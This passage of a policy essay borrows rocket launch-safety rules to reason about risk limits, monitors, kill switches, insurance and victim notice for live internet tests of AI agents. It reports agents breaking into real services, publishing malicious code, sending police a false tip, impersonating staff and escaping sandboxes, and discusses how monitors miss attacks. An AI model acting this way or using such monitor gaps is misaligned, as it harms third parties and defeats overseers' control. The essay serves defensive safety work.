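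Checking again would help with those 12 attacks but not with the 20 that the monitor always missed. For the same reason, a tester cannot assume that a monitor with a 50% detection rate will almost certainly flag a run with several harmful actions. The monitor would have a 94% chance of detecting at least one of four such actions if each check were independent, but it might miss even a hundred if they were all of a kind it fails to detect.

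These attacks were specially designed, and Anthropic described the monitoring in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, so the result may not apply to its newer monitors. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports much better results for a commercial monitor of coding agents, which catches 93% of high-severity failures and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless actions. Apollo measured this itself, and the figures don't show how the monitor would perform on an agent set to attack computers. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that a single monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how researchers generated the examples.

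Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem in a long run. The Opus 4.7 agent in one of Anthropic's incidents took about 1,800 actions before it found a real company. If 1% of actions set off a false alarm, a harmless run of that length would set off 18 on average. If every alarm ended the run, the run would have practically no chance of finishing. Even at a rate of 0.1%, only about one run in six would finish.

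A tester could pause the run at each alarm and have someone review it. If a review takes two minutes, 18 alarms take 36 minutes, and reviewing 100 such runs takes 60 hours. Reviewers may then start dismissing alarms too readily. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where people sometimes dismissed automated warnings about model training environments as false and left flawed environments in use. The tester should therefore include the reviewer's mistakes in d, because the run continues when a reviewer wrongly dismisses an alarm.

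### Why an agent is harder to track than a rocket

No measurement predicts the harm an agent will do in the way that a rocket's position and velocity predict roughly where it will land. When an agent proposes a change to a software project, the network traffic may look the same whether the code is useful or malicious. The harm depends on what the code does, whether the maintainer accepts it and who runs it afterwards.

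A rocket's impact point also moves continuously, so the operator can leave a margin between the limit and the town, but an agent can go from permitted work to serious harm in a single action. Testers can watch for warning signs, such as a new account, a large upload or a connection to an unfamiliar address, but these don't measure how close the agent is to harming someone. The Tor traffic in AISI's test was a useful sign, but it triggered an alert only after the agent had approached real people.

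Section 450.108 requires the data for an abort decision to be available in both normal and malfunctioning flight. Agent monitors often depend on a model's written reasoning, which may not reveal the problem when something goes wrong. For example, a monitor reading Mythos 5's reasoning could wrongly conclude that a real environment was simulated.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that AISI's pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. A tester should therefore measure d again for each new model. Unlike debris, an agent may also act to avoid being stopped.

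### How long stopping takes

AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert in July and also disabled internal access to the most capable models. But the activity had begun three days before the alert.

An agent can take many actions in that time. The table assumes one every ten seconds, with no breaks. The one-minute delay is invented, and the others come from AISI's incident and company procedures.

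| How the run stops | Delay | Actions by one agent |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor blocks the action before it happens | None | 0 |
| Software ends the run after one minute | 1 minute | 6 |
| Staff use all the time OpenAI allows for review | 30 minutes | 180 |
| Staff contain the incident an hour after the alert | 1 hour | 360 |
| The alert comes three days after the activity begins | 3 days | About 26,000 |

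Most of the actions would be harmless, but an hour was long enough for Mythos 5's malicious package to reach 15 outside systems.

OpenAI changed its procedure after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios, an AI monitor now reads agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Doubt therefore leads to a pause, as it does when tracking data is lost during a launch. OpenAI wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

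OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. With that much warning, even a 30-minute review would have left plenty of time to act. But OpenAI built this monitoring after learning how the incident unfolded, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch a different one.

If stopping a run takes time, the tester can limit what the agent does in the meantime. A gate that allows one upload or message every ten minutes would let through about three during a 30-minute review, compared with as many as 180 without the gate. It would slow some legitimate tests, though most agents need to download far more often than they need to upload or send messages.

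### What stopping cannot undo

Even if a tester ends a run immediately, they may be unable to recall a message that someone has read or code that someone has installed. Deleting a stolen file from the test machine does not remove copies elsewhere. AISI needed GitHub's help to clean up after its test. Abandoned accounts and instructions can help later agents until someone removes them.

If an action cannot be undone, someone has to decide whether to allow it before it takes effect. A gate could let the agent read permitted pages freely but hold every message, upload, purchase or new registration until a person approves it. If only five of 1,800 actions need approval, the reviewer has five decisions to make. The reviewer may still approve malicious code that looks harmless, so if the test doesn't require publishing anything, blocking publication altogether is simpler.

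In a comparable check under launch rules, the operator sets limits that keep a rocket from entering a period of much greater public exposure if a critical measurement is outside the expected range. The operator may therefore have to abort a flight while it is still over the sea, even if it would otherwise let the flight continue over land. An agent tester could start every run offline and connect the agent to the internet only after checking that it has stayed within scope and that the monitor and gate are working. Some problems, such as an impossible task, would then show up before outsiders were exposed, though the agent might still behave differently once online.

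Stopping a run can leave a problem behind if the agent is partway through changing someone's system. Launch rules address a similar danger by requiring limits designed to avoid an abort that creates more risk than continuing. But if the agent has entered a system without authorisation, letting it continue to repair the damage would mean more unauthorised access, and the repair might fail. The tester should normally stop the run, save its records and tell the system's owner exactly what the agent changed.

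Researchers may also want to let misbehaviour continue to study it. The FAA does not count collecting data about a failure as a useful mission, so an operator cannot use it to justify extra public risk from a failing rocket. The same rule makes sense for agents, especially since AISI's researchers later studied the July attack by replaying it offline.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security to make rules requiring certain companies to keep the ability to stop their AI systems.

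The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a company to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring gradual responses, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or returning to an earlier version.

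The requirements would apply to a system only if its development used more than $100 million of computing power, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Non-commercial operators would be exempt, so the bill would not cover AISI's testing.

Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which includes interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The department could then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve its records and the model, notify users where feasible, and confirm that it had complied. It could appeal, but asking the department to reconsider would not suspend the order. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million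 a day for defying an emergency order.

The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill limits the term to tests in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions. A test that reaches the real internet arguably no longer fits that description, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so it is unclear whether it would cover a break-in like the one that preceded the bill. Developers might run fewer contained tests if every bad result became a federal incident, which is a good reason to exempt those tests, but that reason is much weaker once an agent reaches a third party.

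The bill itself sets no required reliability or maximum stopping time. Within 180 days of enactment, the department would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, and these could include such figures. Without them, a company could have a working off switch and still leave an agent running for three days because nobody noticed a problem.

The bill has not become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. Otherwise, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January.

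## Who authorises a test and who pays for damage

A termination system protects outsiders only if somebody is willing to use it, and people who need a test's results have a reason to let the test run a little longer. Launch regulation deals with this conflict by dividing the decisions among several parties. It also settles before the flight who will pay for any damage.

### Who decides at a launch

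The rocket's operator proposes a flight and submits its safety analysis to the FAA, which grants or refuses the licence. Other agencies oversee other aspects of commercial spaceflight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025).

Section 450.103 requires the operator to have a mission director and a separate safety official for each launch. The mission director gives the final approval to proceed. The safety official independently checks whether the operation complies with the licence and reports any concerns directly to the mission director, who must address them. Both may work for the operator, but at federal ranges such as Cape Canaveral, a military officer outside the company has traditionally had the power to destroy a straying rocket.

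Agent testers usually combine these roles. In July AISI designed the exercise, granted internet access, judged the risk to outsiders acceptable and ran the agents. Its job is to find out what models can do, which gave it a reason to prefer the more revealing test even though it has no product to sell. A developer has a stronger conflict of interest, because it often needs the results before it can release a model.

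Until this summer, people who thought about the risks of outside testing were mostly worried about risks other than an agent attacking strangers on its own initiative. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) classifies the security risks of letting outsiders test a model, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its seven categories include theft of the model, stolen credentials and access that outlasts the test, but none covers attacks of this kind.

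### New checks on testers

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most of its testing, after completing the first phase of its security work with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. That work included improving how AISI makes decisions about risk during evaluations. The centre's involvement is useful because its staff don't depend on the test results, but supporting the work doesn't give the centre the power to block a test. If the centre or another body could refuse a live test, the arrangement would be closer to a launch licence.

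Under Anthropic's August conditions, the developer has a say in whether an outside test gets a live internet connection. Before that, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, using automated checks after the fact. It admits that its earlier security drive missed outside evaluations "above all". It has resumed external cyber tests of unreleased models under the new conditions, which it also follows internally.

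The developer's say is a second check, but a developer and its contractor may both want a test to go ahead, and nobody in the discussion represents the people at risk. The published conditions also don't require testers to carry insurance or to notify anyone harmed by an agent.

AISI and Anthropic both said they planned to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, independently review their incidents. AISI was still working out the scope of its review with METR when it published its report. Such a review can correct an organisation's account of its own failure, but it comes after the damage, and here the organisations under review chose the reviewer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the same criticism of AI safety claims in general, which it says rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by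 assessors they selected. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that such plans are premature, because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an auditor could verify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. This is a serious problem for assessing long-term risks, but less so for a live test, which depends on simpler claims. An auditor can check whether a closed environment is actually closed, whether the exercise has a solution and whether the off switch works, without a theory of the model's goals.

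If AISI became Britain's licensing body, it would have to license its own tests, and it would be in a weak position to refuse anyone else's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, described reports in September that both companies would keep new models from it. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that the institute was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

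Australia has issued guidance instead. The government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise cyber tests. It warns them not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and advises them to rehearse emergency shutdowns. The guidance makes it clearer who inside an organisation is responsible, but the organisation still approves its own test.

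### How launch law decides who pays

Before a launch, the operator must show that it can pay for damage, normally by buying insurance. The amount depends on the *maximum probable loss*, which eCFR's *§ 440.3 Definitions* describes as the greatest loss from injury or property damage that is "reasonably expected" to result. A loss counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least one in ten million for third parties, or one in 100,000 for government property and personnel. The government accepts more risk to itself because, unlike the public, it supports launches.

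Under eCFR's *§ 440.7 Determination of maximum probable loss*, the FAA sets this figure using data from the operator, after consulting other affected parts of government. It normally has 90 days to decide, and it can change the figure at any time before the licensed activity ends if new information warrants it.

Until 2015 the calculation was simple. The FAA estimated how many people falling debris would injure or kill, multiplied by 1.5 for fires and collapsed buildings near the launch site, and valued each casualty at $3 million. It then added half as much again for property. Ten casualties from debris would have produced

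10 × 1.5 × $3 million × 1.5 = $67.5 million

The FAA's *Report to Congress* (2021) acknowledges that this method did not necessarily match the real risks of a launch. The agency now builds a risk profile by simulating thousands of accidents, each with a probability and a specific number of casualties. It takes the insurance figure from the point on the profile where the probability is one in ten million.

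Setting a dollar value on a casualty remained a problem. The FAA had used $3 million since 1988, and a study it commissioned suggested roughly doubling that. The researchers had no launch casualties among the public to study and could not access a database of payouts for similar accidents. The $3 million is much lower than the value of a statistical life because it estimates what an injured person or a bereaved family might claim in court.

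Claims then fall into three layers.

| Layer | Who pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| First | The operator's insurer | Up to the maximum probable loss, and never more than $500 million |
| Second | The federal government, if Congress provides the money | Up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or about $3 billion by 2016 |
| Third | The operator, or whoever is legally liable | Anything above that |

The FAA can require less insurance if the market doesn't offer enough at a reasonable price. The government's layer of coverage was due to end in September 2025, but SpaceNews reports that the annual defence bill extended it to September 2028. This coverage is partly a subsidy, since Congress wanted American launch companies to be able to compete abroad. It also reflects a treaty that makes a country absolutely liable for damage its launches do on the ground or to aircraft in flight. No such treaty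 covers a test agent that attacks someone in another country.

A launch policy has to cover the operator's contractors, customers and subcontractors as well as the operator, and those parties agree not to sue one another for their own losses. This arrangement would be useful for agent tests even if the other launch rules were not adopted, because an injured bystander can claim without first proving which company made the mistake. After the break-ins from Irregular's environments, a victim might have had to establish whether the developer or the contractor was responsible for the open connection, and the two had apparently understood that connection differently.

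### Whether an insurer could work out the figure

The launch definition, if used word for word, would cover almost none of the harm from the agent tests of 2026. It includes only injury and damage to tangible property, so it would exclude stolen credentials, deleted records and wasted police time. A tester would first have to widen it to include data, lost business and the cost of cleaning up.

The harder problem is the cut-off. If losses follow the Pareto law, the maximum probable loss is

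L = u × (p ÷ q)^(1 ÷ α)

Here p is the chance that a campaign causes an incident costing at least u, q is the cut-off probability, and α is the exponent. The table uses the invented campaign from earlier, with a 1 in 5 chance of an incident costing at least $10,000. The 1 in 1,000 cut-off is an alternative for comparison.

| Exponent | Maximum probable loss at 1 in 10 million | At 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
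| 1.5 | $159 million | $340,000 |
| 0.85 | $260 billion | $5 million |
| 0.7 | $10 trillion | $19 million |
| 0.6 | $320 trillion | $68 million |

No insurer could use the answer at the launch cut-off, because it depends almost entirely on an exponent that nobody has measured for agents, and the last figure exceeds the yearly output of the world economy. At an exponent of 0.7, damage would exceed even a policy at the $500 million cap in about one in 9,700 campaigns, roughly a thousand times as often as the launch cut-off allows.

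The looser cut-off gives figures that an insurer could at least discuss. But if each campaign has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing losses above its cover, 200 campaigns a year would produce such a loss about once every five years. Under the launch arrangement, taxpayers would pay much of the amount above the cover.

A loss ceiling would make insurance easier, since the insurer would only need to cover losses up to the ceiling. With a ceiling of $1 million and an exponent of 0.7, the average payout would be about $22,000 per campaign, and the premium would be somewhat higher than that. But the launch cut-off requires that the ceiling fail in no more than one in 2 million incidents, which nobody can show today. An insurer that sold cover on easier terms would still have a reason to inspect the environment beforehand, because it would lose money if the tester had been careless.

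Existing insurance policies may not cover much of the damage. Cyber insurance mainly covers companies against attacks by others, and insurers commonly exclude deliberate or criminal acts by the customer. A dispute over whether an agent's break-in was "deliberate" could take years. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to add standard clauses, written by the data company Verisk, to general liability policies to exclude harm arising from generative AI.

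Victims' own insurance may also have a gap. Since 2023, the Lloyd's market has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. A small intrusion from a test by AISI, which is part of a government, would fall far below that threshold. But a worm might reach it, and the victims' insurers could then argue over whether an accident in a government test counts as a state-backed attack.

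### Telling the people affected

Victims can't claim for damage they don't know about, and they can't change a stolen password either. The delays in 2026 varied widely.

| What the agent did | When | When the people affected learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted GitHub and its users in AISI's test | 25 to 28 July | GitHub knew before AISI published its report on 4 August |
| Sent Philadelphia police a false tip | 18 July | 7 October, 81 days later |
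| Breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | June | The government learned in September |

The last case involved an OpenAI agent. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The Philadelphia police also called their delay unacceptable. AISI was much quicker, partly because its security system raised an alert during the runs. It contacted GitHub, GitHub's users and other affected parties.

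Most of the delay in notifying a victim can occur before the tester discovers the damage. Anthropic's first search missed a break-in from January, so the company could not have told that victim for at least six months. A rule that requires notice within, say, three days of discovery would not have shortened that wait, and would even give testers a slight incentive not to look. The rule therefore also needs a deadline for reviewing the transcripts of every live run after it ends.

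The delay also affects the people whose data was exposed. Under European data protection law, an organisation normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to report it to its regulator. If a tester waits three months to tell a hospital that an agent has read its records, the hospital's patients wait at least as long to find out.

### The law as it stands

Computer misuse law deals mainly with intent and punishment, so a victim who wants compensation will usually have to sue for negligence and prove that the tester failed to take reasonable care. Courts in Britain and the United States are often reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses to someone who had no relationship with the defendant, and most of what the agents did in 2026 caused purely financial losses.

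A draft American law, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The law would help victims considerably by removing the argument about intent, but developer liability fits some tests better than others. Anthropic trained Mythos 5, while AISI connected it to the internet and had the misuse filters turned off. If only Anthropic paid for damage, AISI would have less reason to be careful, so the two would need an agreement to share the cost.

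In Europe, the main dispute is whether the AI Act applies to such tests. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers consider such testing exempt as research. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

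As adopted in 2024, the act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". A test that breaks into a real company seems to fit that phrase. However, the act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and a developer could argue that a hacking exercise which everyone believed was offline does not meet that definition. That reading would treat a tester who forgot to check the connection more leniently than one who openly planned a real-world trial, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the exception. The exclusion is also weaker for models already on the market, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip.

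### Paying victims in place of setting a limit

If testers paid for all the damage they caused, nobody would have to decide in advance how much harm is acceptable. A tester would run a campaign if it was worth more than the expected bill, and would buy any precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. Testers know more about their own systems than a regulator does, so they might find cheaper precautions than a rule would require. Victims would also receive compensation, whereas a numeric limit alone doesn't require testers who stay within it to pay them anything.

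Making testers pay for damage works only if victims find out. Suppose a $3,000 precaution would prevent $10,000 of expected harm, but only a quarter of that harm ever leads to a claim. The precaution then saves the tester $2,500, which is less than it costs. A court could correct for this by awarding four times the damage if it knew what share of harm went undetected, but it would have little idea of that share for malicious code that strangers install months later.

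Another weakness is that a tester can't pay more than it has, however large the loss. Suppose a contractor has $10 million in assets and no insurance, the exponent is 0.7, and the worst case is $10 billion. The average incident would cost outsiders about $2.1 million, but the contractor would pay only about $240,000 of it. It would have no financial reason to prevent the other 88%, nearly all of which comes from disasters that would bankrupt it anyway. Compulsory insurance raises the amount that can be paid, but losses above that amount would still not be fully covered.

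Payment also does little for people whom an agent has deceived or whose private data it has exposed. If the tester is a public body, taxpayers fund the payment, so it may not change the behaviour of the people who approved the test.

Launch law requires operators both to stay within a casualty limit and to carry insurance, so an operator with $500 million of insurance still can't fly above the limit. Agent testers have more reason to combine the two, because their victims are harder to find and their largest losses are harder to insure. A campaign should be allowed to run only if it is within the limit, and the tester should still pay for any damage it does. For small financial losses, a tester could also set money aside before the campaign, so that a maintainer with a $500 clean-up bill doesn't need a lawyer to recover the money.

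## A decision to connect or not, worked through with numbers

Suppose a laboratory wants to repeat AISI's July test, with 122 runs, the same mix of models and the misuse filters off. It could give the agents open internet access, a live connection with a termination system, access to a short list of sites, or an offline copy of whatever they need. Only some of the inputs to that choice come from data.

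| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 122 | AISI's July test |
| Out-of-scope runs expected | 10 | The July count, assuming the models behave the same way again |
| Campaign limit | 0.0001 casualty-equivalents | Borrowed from launch rules as an example |
| Value of one casualty-equivalent | $14.2 million | Official US value of a statistical life, 2025 |
| Unstopped out-of-scope runs that cause a loss | 100% | Assumed, and pessimistic |
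| Average loss, light tail | $30,000 | Assumed: Pareto law, exponent 1.5, $10 billion cap |
| Average loss, heavy tail | $2.1 million | Assumed: Pareto law, exponent 0.7, same cap |

The limit allows an expected loss of 0.0001 × $14.2 million, or $1,420. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $13.7 million for 2024, which would have given $1,370, so the yearly update makes little difference. The definition of a casualty matters much more. The $1,420 allowance is generous because it treats every casualty as a death. Treating each one as a serious injury, valued at $1.5 million, would allow only $150.

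The 100% in the table is strict for the laboratory, since AISI found no real-world harm from its ten bad runs, but a lower figure would mean relying on outsiders to be careful.

### Open internet

If nothing stops the agents, the $1,420 limit has to cover the cost to outsiders of all ten out-of-scope runs, an average of $142 each. At $50 an hour, that allows for less than three hours of outsiders' time per run, or 28 hours for the whole campaign. Nobody has published how long GitHub and the maintainer spent dealing with the July agents, but it could easily have been more than 28 hours. The July test may therefore have exceeded this limit even though AISI found no real-world harm.

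The losses far exceed the allowance under either assumed average. Ten runs at $30,000 each come to $300,000, about 211 times the allowance, and ten at $2.1 million each come to $21 million.

A better-behaved model could pass in principle. With the light tail, it would have to go out of scope in no more than about one run in 2,600, and showing this would take about 7,700 runs with no out-of-scope actions. The five models that took no such actions in July had only 44 runs between them.

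### Live access with a termination system

A termination system adds one term:

expected loss = out-of-scope runs × share not stopped × average loss

Setting the expected loss to $1,420 gives the share of out-of-scope runs that the system has to stop. The zero-failure rule then gives the number of trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the system stops at least that share. The middle row assumes heavy-tailed losses capped at $1 million per run.

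| Average loss | Share the system must stop | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 99.5% | 632 |
| $109,000 | 99.87% | About 2,300 |
| $2.1 million | 99.993% | About 44,300 |

A trial here means a simulated run in which an agent tries something out of scope, so that the monitor and the switch both have to work. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, so 632 trials would take about 1,050 runs. If each run lasts ten hours and 100 agents run in parallel, that would take four or five days. The 44,300 trials would take about ten months, by which time the laboratory would probably want to test a newer model. If the monitor or the switch fails once, the number of trials needed rises from 632 to about 1,000.

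Those trials also have to differ from one another, so running each of AISI's 100 scenarios six or seven times would not be enough.

Published monitoring results either fall short of what even the light tail requires or meet it only under favourable conditions. With the 93% detection rate of Apollo Research's monitor and a switch that never failed, the expected loss would be $21,000, about 15 times the allowance. AISI found miss rates of 0.2% to 23% for a single monitor, which correspond to an expected loss of $600 to $69,000, so the same monitor could pass or fail depending on who designed the test.

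A separate limit on deception could be stricter than the financial limit. The tester in the earlier example allowed at most a 1 in 100 chance of deceiving anyone. If every unstopped out-of-scope run would deceive somebody, the system would have to stop 99.9% of out-of-scope runs, which takes about 3,000 trials to show. With the light tail, the financial limit means stopping only 99.5%, so the deception limit would set the requirement.

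Some of the conduct that a deception limit is meant to prevent causes little financial loss, so the financial limit would barely restrict it. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents in an outside evaluation probed the research group's site and impersonated staff. They accessed no private data, so the financial loss may have been small. The evaluation concerned alignment, which suggests that hacking exercises aren't the only tests that need these limits.

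### A short list of sites

AISI and Anthropic now treat a live internet connection as an exception that must be justified. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2026) lists ten principles for managing agents. The first is "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access it needs for its task.

A filter that allows only downloads from five named sites would still let the agents fetch the tools they need. It would reduce the number of out-of-scope runs that could reach a third party and the damage each could do, but the calculation would also have to include the chance that the filter fails.

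Suppose, with invented figures, that one out-of-scope run in ten finds a way to do harm through the permitted sites, for example by exploiting a flaw in a server. The loss ceiling is $1 million per run, and the monitor stops 99% of the harmful attempts. With the heavy tail, the expected loss through the permitted sites is

10 × 0.1 × 0.01 × $109,000 = $1,090

Suppose also that one out-of-scope run in 1,000 gets past the filter and that the monitor still stops 99% of those. Losses beyond the filter have no $1 million ceiling, so this adds

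10 × 0.001 × 0.01 × $2.1 million = $210

The total is $1,300, and the campaign passes with a monitor that is 99% reliable, where the deception limit required 99.9%. But an agent clever enough to defeat the filter may also evade the monitor. If the monitor catches none of the runs that get past the filter, the $210 becomes $21,000 and the campaign fails.

To support these figures, the tester would need about 300 varied trials of the monitor and 3,000 escape attempts against the filter, all without a failure. In the escape tests that Anthropic asks for, the model looks for weaknesses in the configuration and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Ideally, the tests run inside a second isolated environment so that a successful escape doesn't become a real incident. The one-in-ten figure is harder to support because it depends on the security of the permitted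 sites, so the tester should ask the sites' operators before relying on it.

The loss of realism depends on what the test measures. It is very small if the agent only needs standard tools to break into a simulated network, although the agent can't search the web for a recently published exploit, rent a server or open an email account, as a criminal could. If the laboratory wants to know whether the agent can manipulate people, the filter blocks the behaviour being measured. A live test on strangers would be unacceptable anyway, but employees who have agreed to take part could play the targets.

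### An offline copy

The laboratory could instead copy the software library, documentation and other services onto its own machines and run everything in a sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes sandboxes as isolated environments for testing and monitoring AI, where an agent's commands have limited access to external systems. The agents may go out of scope as often as before, but they can reach outsiders only if they break out or somebody has left a connection open.

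The best available record of mistaken connections is Anthropic's search, which found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. At that rate, a campaign of 122 runs would have 0.0052 break-ins on average. The expected loss would be about $156 with the light tail, which is within the allowance, and $10,900 with the heavy tail, nearly eight times the allowance. So an offline test conducted with the care that was usual before July might not have met the limit.

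But checking for an open connection is easy. If a check before each run finds 95% of open connections, the heavy-tail figure drops to $545. The laboratory can show that the check is this reliable by secretly opening a connection in 59 test environments and seeing whether the check finds every one. It needs to plant different kinds of fault, such as a forgotten proxy or a software mirror that fetches missing files from the public internet, because a check that looks only for direct connections would pass 59 identical trials and still miss other faults. These 59 trials are quick and endanger nobody, while a live connection would need 44,300.

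The record doesn't cover agents that break out by themselves. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, Alspach (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents compromised four services in all. Experts quoted in the article doubt that standard network restrictions are still enough for the most capable models, and suggest air-gapped environments, which have no link to outside networks. An outside tester would find this difficult because the sandbox needs a connection to the developer's servers.

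After the $545 for mistaken connections, $875 of the allowance remains for escapes. With the heavy tail, that permits one unstopped escape in about 2,400 campaigns, a rate far too low to confirm by testing the sandbox alone. If a monitor independently stops 99% of escapes, the sandbox may fail in one run in about 2,900, which 8,800 attempts without an escape would show. An offline test therefore needs a monitor too.

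OpenAI has tried this kind of testing on a large scale. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack the boundaries of new offline environments. The agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. These discoveries are a good reason to run such tests and not to enter zero for the chance of an escape. After each repair, the tester has to restart the count of clean attempts.

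An offline copy is less realistic than access to a short list of sites. It goes out of date, contains only what somebody thought to include, and may be recognised as artificial by some models. The laboratory can reduce the problem by logging every request the copy couldn't serve, adding any tool that agents repeatedly ask for, and repeating the test. A live connection becomes easier to justify when the agents need something that can't be copied and having it could plausibly change the result.

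Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the most difficult range AISI has built. If a laboratory finds that its simulations have become too easy, a harder range would be a better next step than connecting the model to other people's computers over the real internet, because a live test would add little to what the laboratory learned from the model's success offline.

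The table compares the four designs, using the figures above and an allowance of $1,420.

| Design | What it assumes | Expected loss, light tail | Expected loss, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet | Nothing stops the agents | $300,000 | $21 million |
| Live access with a termination system | The system stops 99.9% | $300 | $21,000 |
| Short list of sites | $1 million ceiling; the monitor stops 99%; the filter fails in 1 out-of-scope run in 1,000 | $280 | $1,300 |
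| Offline copy | A check finds 95% of open connections | $8 | $545, plus escapes |

### Which input decides the result

Live access with a system that stops 99.9% of out-of-scope runs is a useful case because whether it passes depends on which tail is used. It fails with the heavy tail, where the expected loss is about 15 times the allowance. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Expected loss as a multiple of the allowance |
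|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope runs | 5 to 18 (95% interval from July) | 7 to 27 |
| Unstopped runs that cause a loss | 1% to 100% | 0.15 to 15 |
| Share stopped | 99.99% to 93% | 1.5 to about 1,000 |
| Average loss | $30,000 to $65 million | 0.2 to about 460 |
| Value of one casualty-equivalent | $14.2 million to $1.5 million | 15 to 140 |
| Campaign limit | 0.0001 to 0.000015 | 15 to 99 |

The last limit is one campaign's share of the yearly allowance worked out earlier for ten laboratories.

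The average loss and the share of harmful actions the monitor stops affect the result most. A poor monitor worsens it more than anything else, but even one that stops 99.99% doesn't bring the campaign within the limit, whereas a lower average loss does. The tester can't choose how heavy the tail of the loss distribution is, but it can cap the loss. With a cap of $1 million, the expected loss falls to $1,090 and the campaign passes.

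The campaign could also be acceptable if fewer than about 7% of unstopped runs caused a loss. AISI's ten runs without real-world harm are consistent with a rate that low, but also with a rate of 26%. Showing that the rate is below 7% would require letting about 43 agents go after outsiders without stopping them, and finding that none did any harm. No tester should collect that evidence, so the cautious assumption has to stay.

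Once a ceiling is in place, the decision to connect depends on the choice of model. The July mix of models gives ten out-of-scope runs. If all 122 runs used Mythos 5, its July rate would give about 26, and the expected loss would be almost twice the allowance with the same ceiling and termination system.

Changing one input at a time can make a campaign look safer than it is, because several inputs may get worse together. A more capable model may go out of scope more often, evade the monitor and break the ceiling. The laboratory should also calculate at least one case in which all three happen, and treat a narrow pass such as $1,300 as a reason to tighten the controls before connecting.

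### A decision sequence

Some conditions should rule out a live connection however low the average comes out. The tester should keep the test offline if any of the following is true:

- The laboratory hasn't tried an offline version, or the connection wouldn't change what anyone does with the results.
- The task requires the agent to enter a system, or deceive a person, without that party's agreement.
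- The agent could publish code that strangers might run, or the loss has no ceiling for some other reason.
- Nobody has confirmed that the agent can solve the task with what it has, or the fictional target shares its name with a real organisation.
- One identifiable person, such as the maintainer of software used in the exercise, would face a risk above the individual limit.
- Comparable runs have already attacked outsiders, and the tester hasn't found and fixed the cause.

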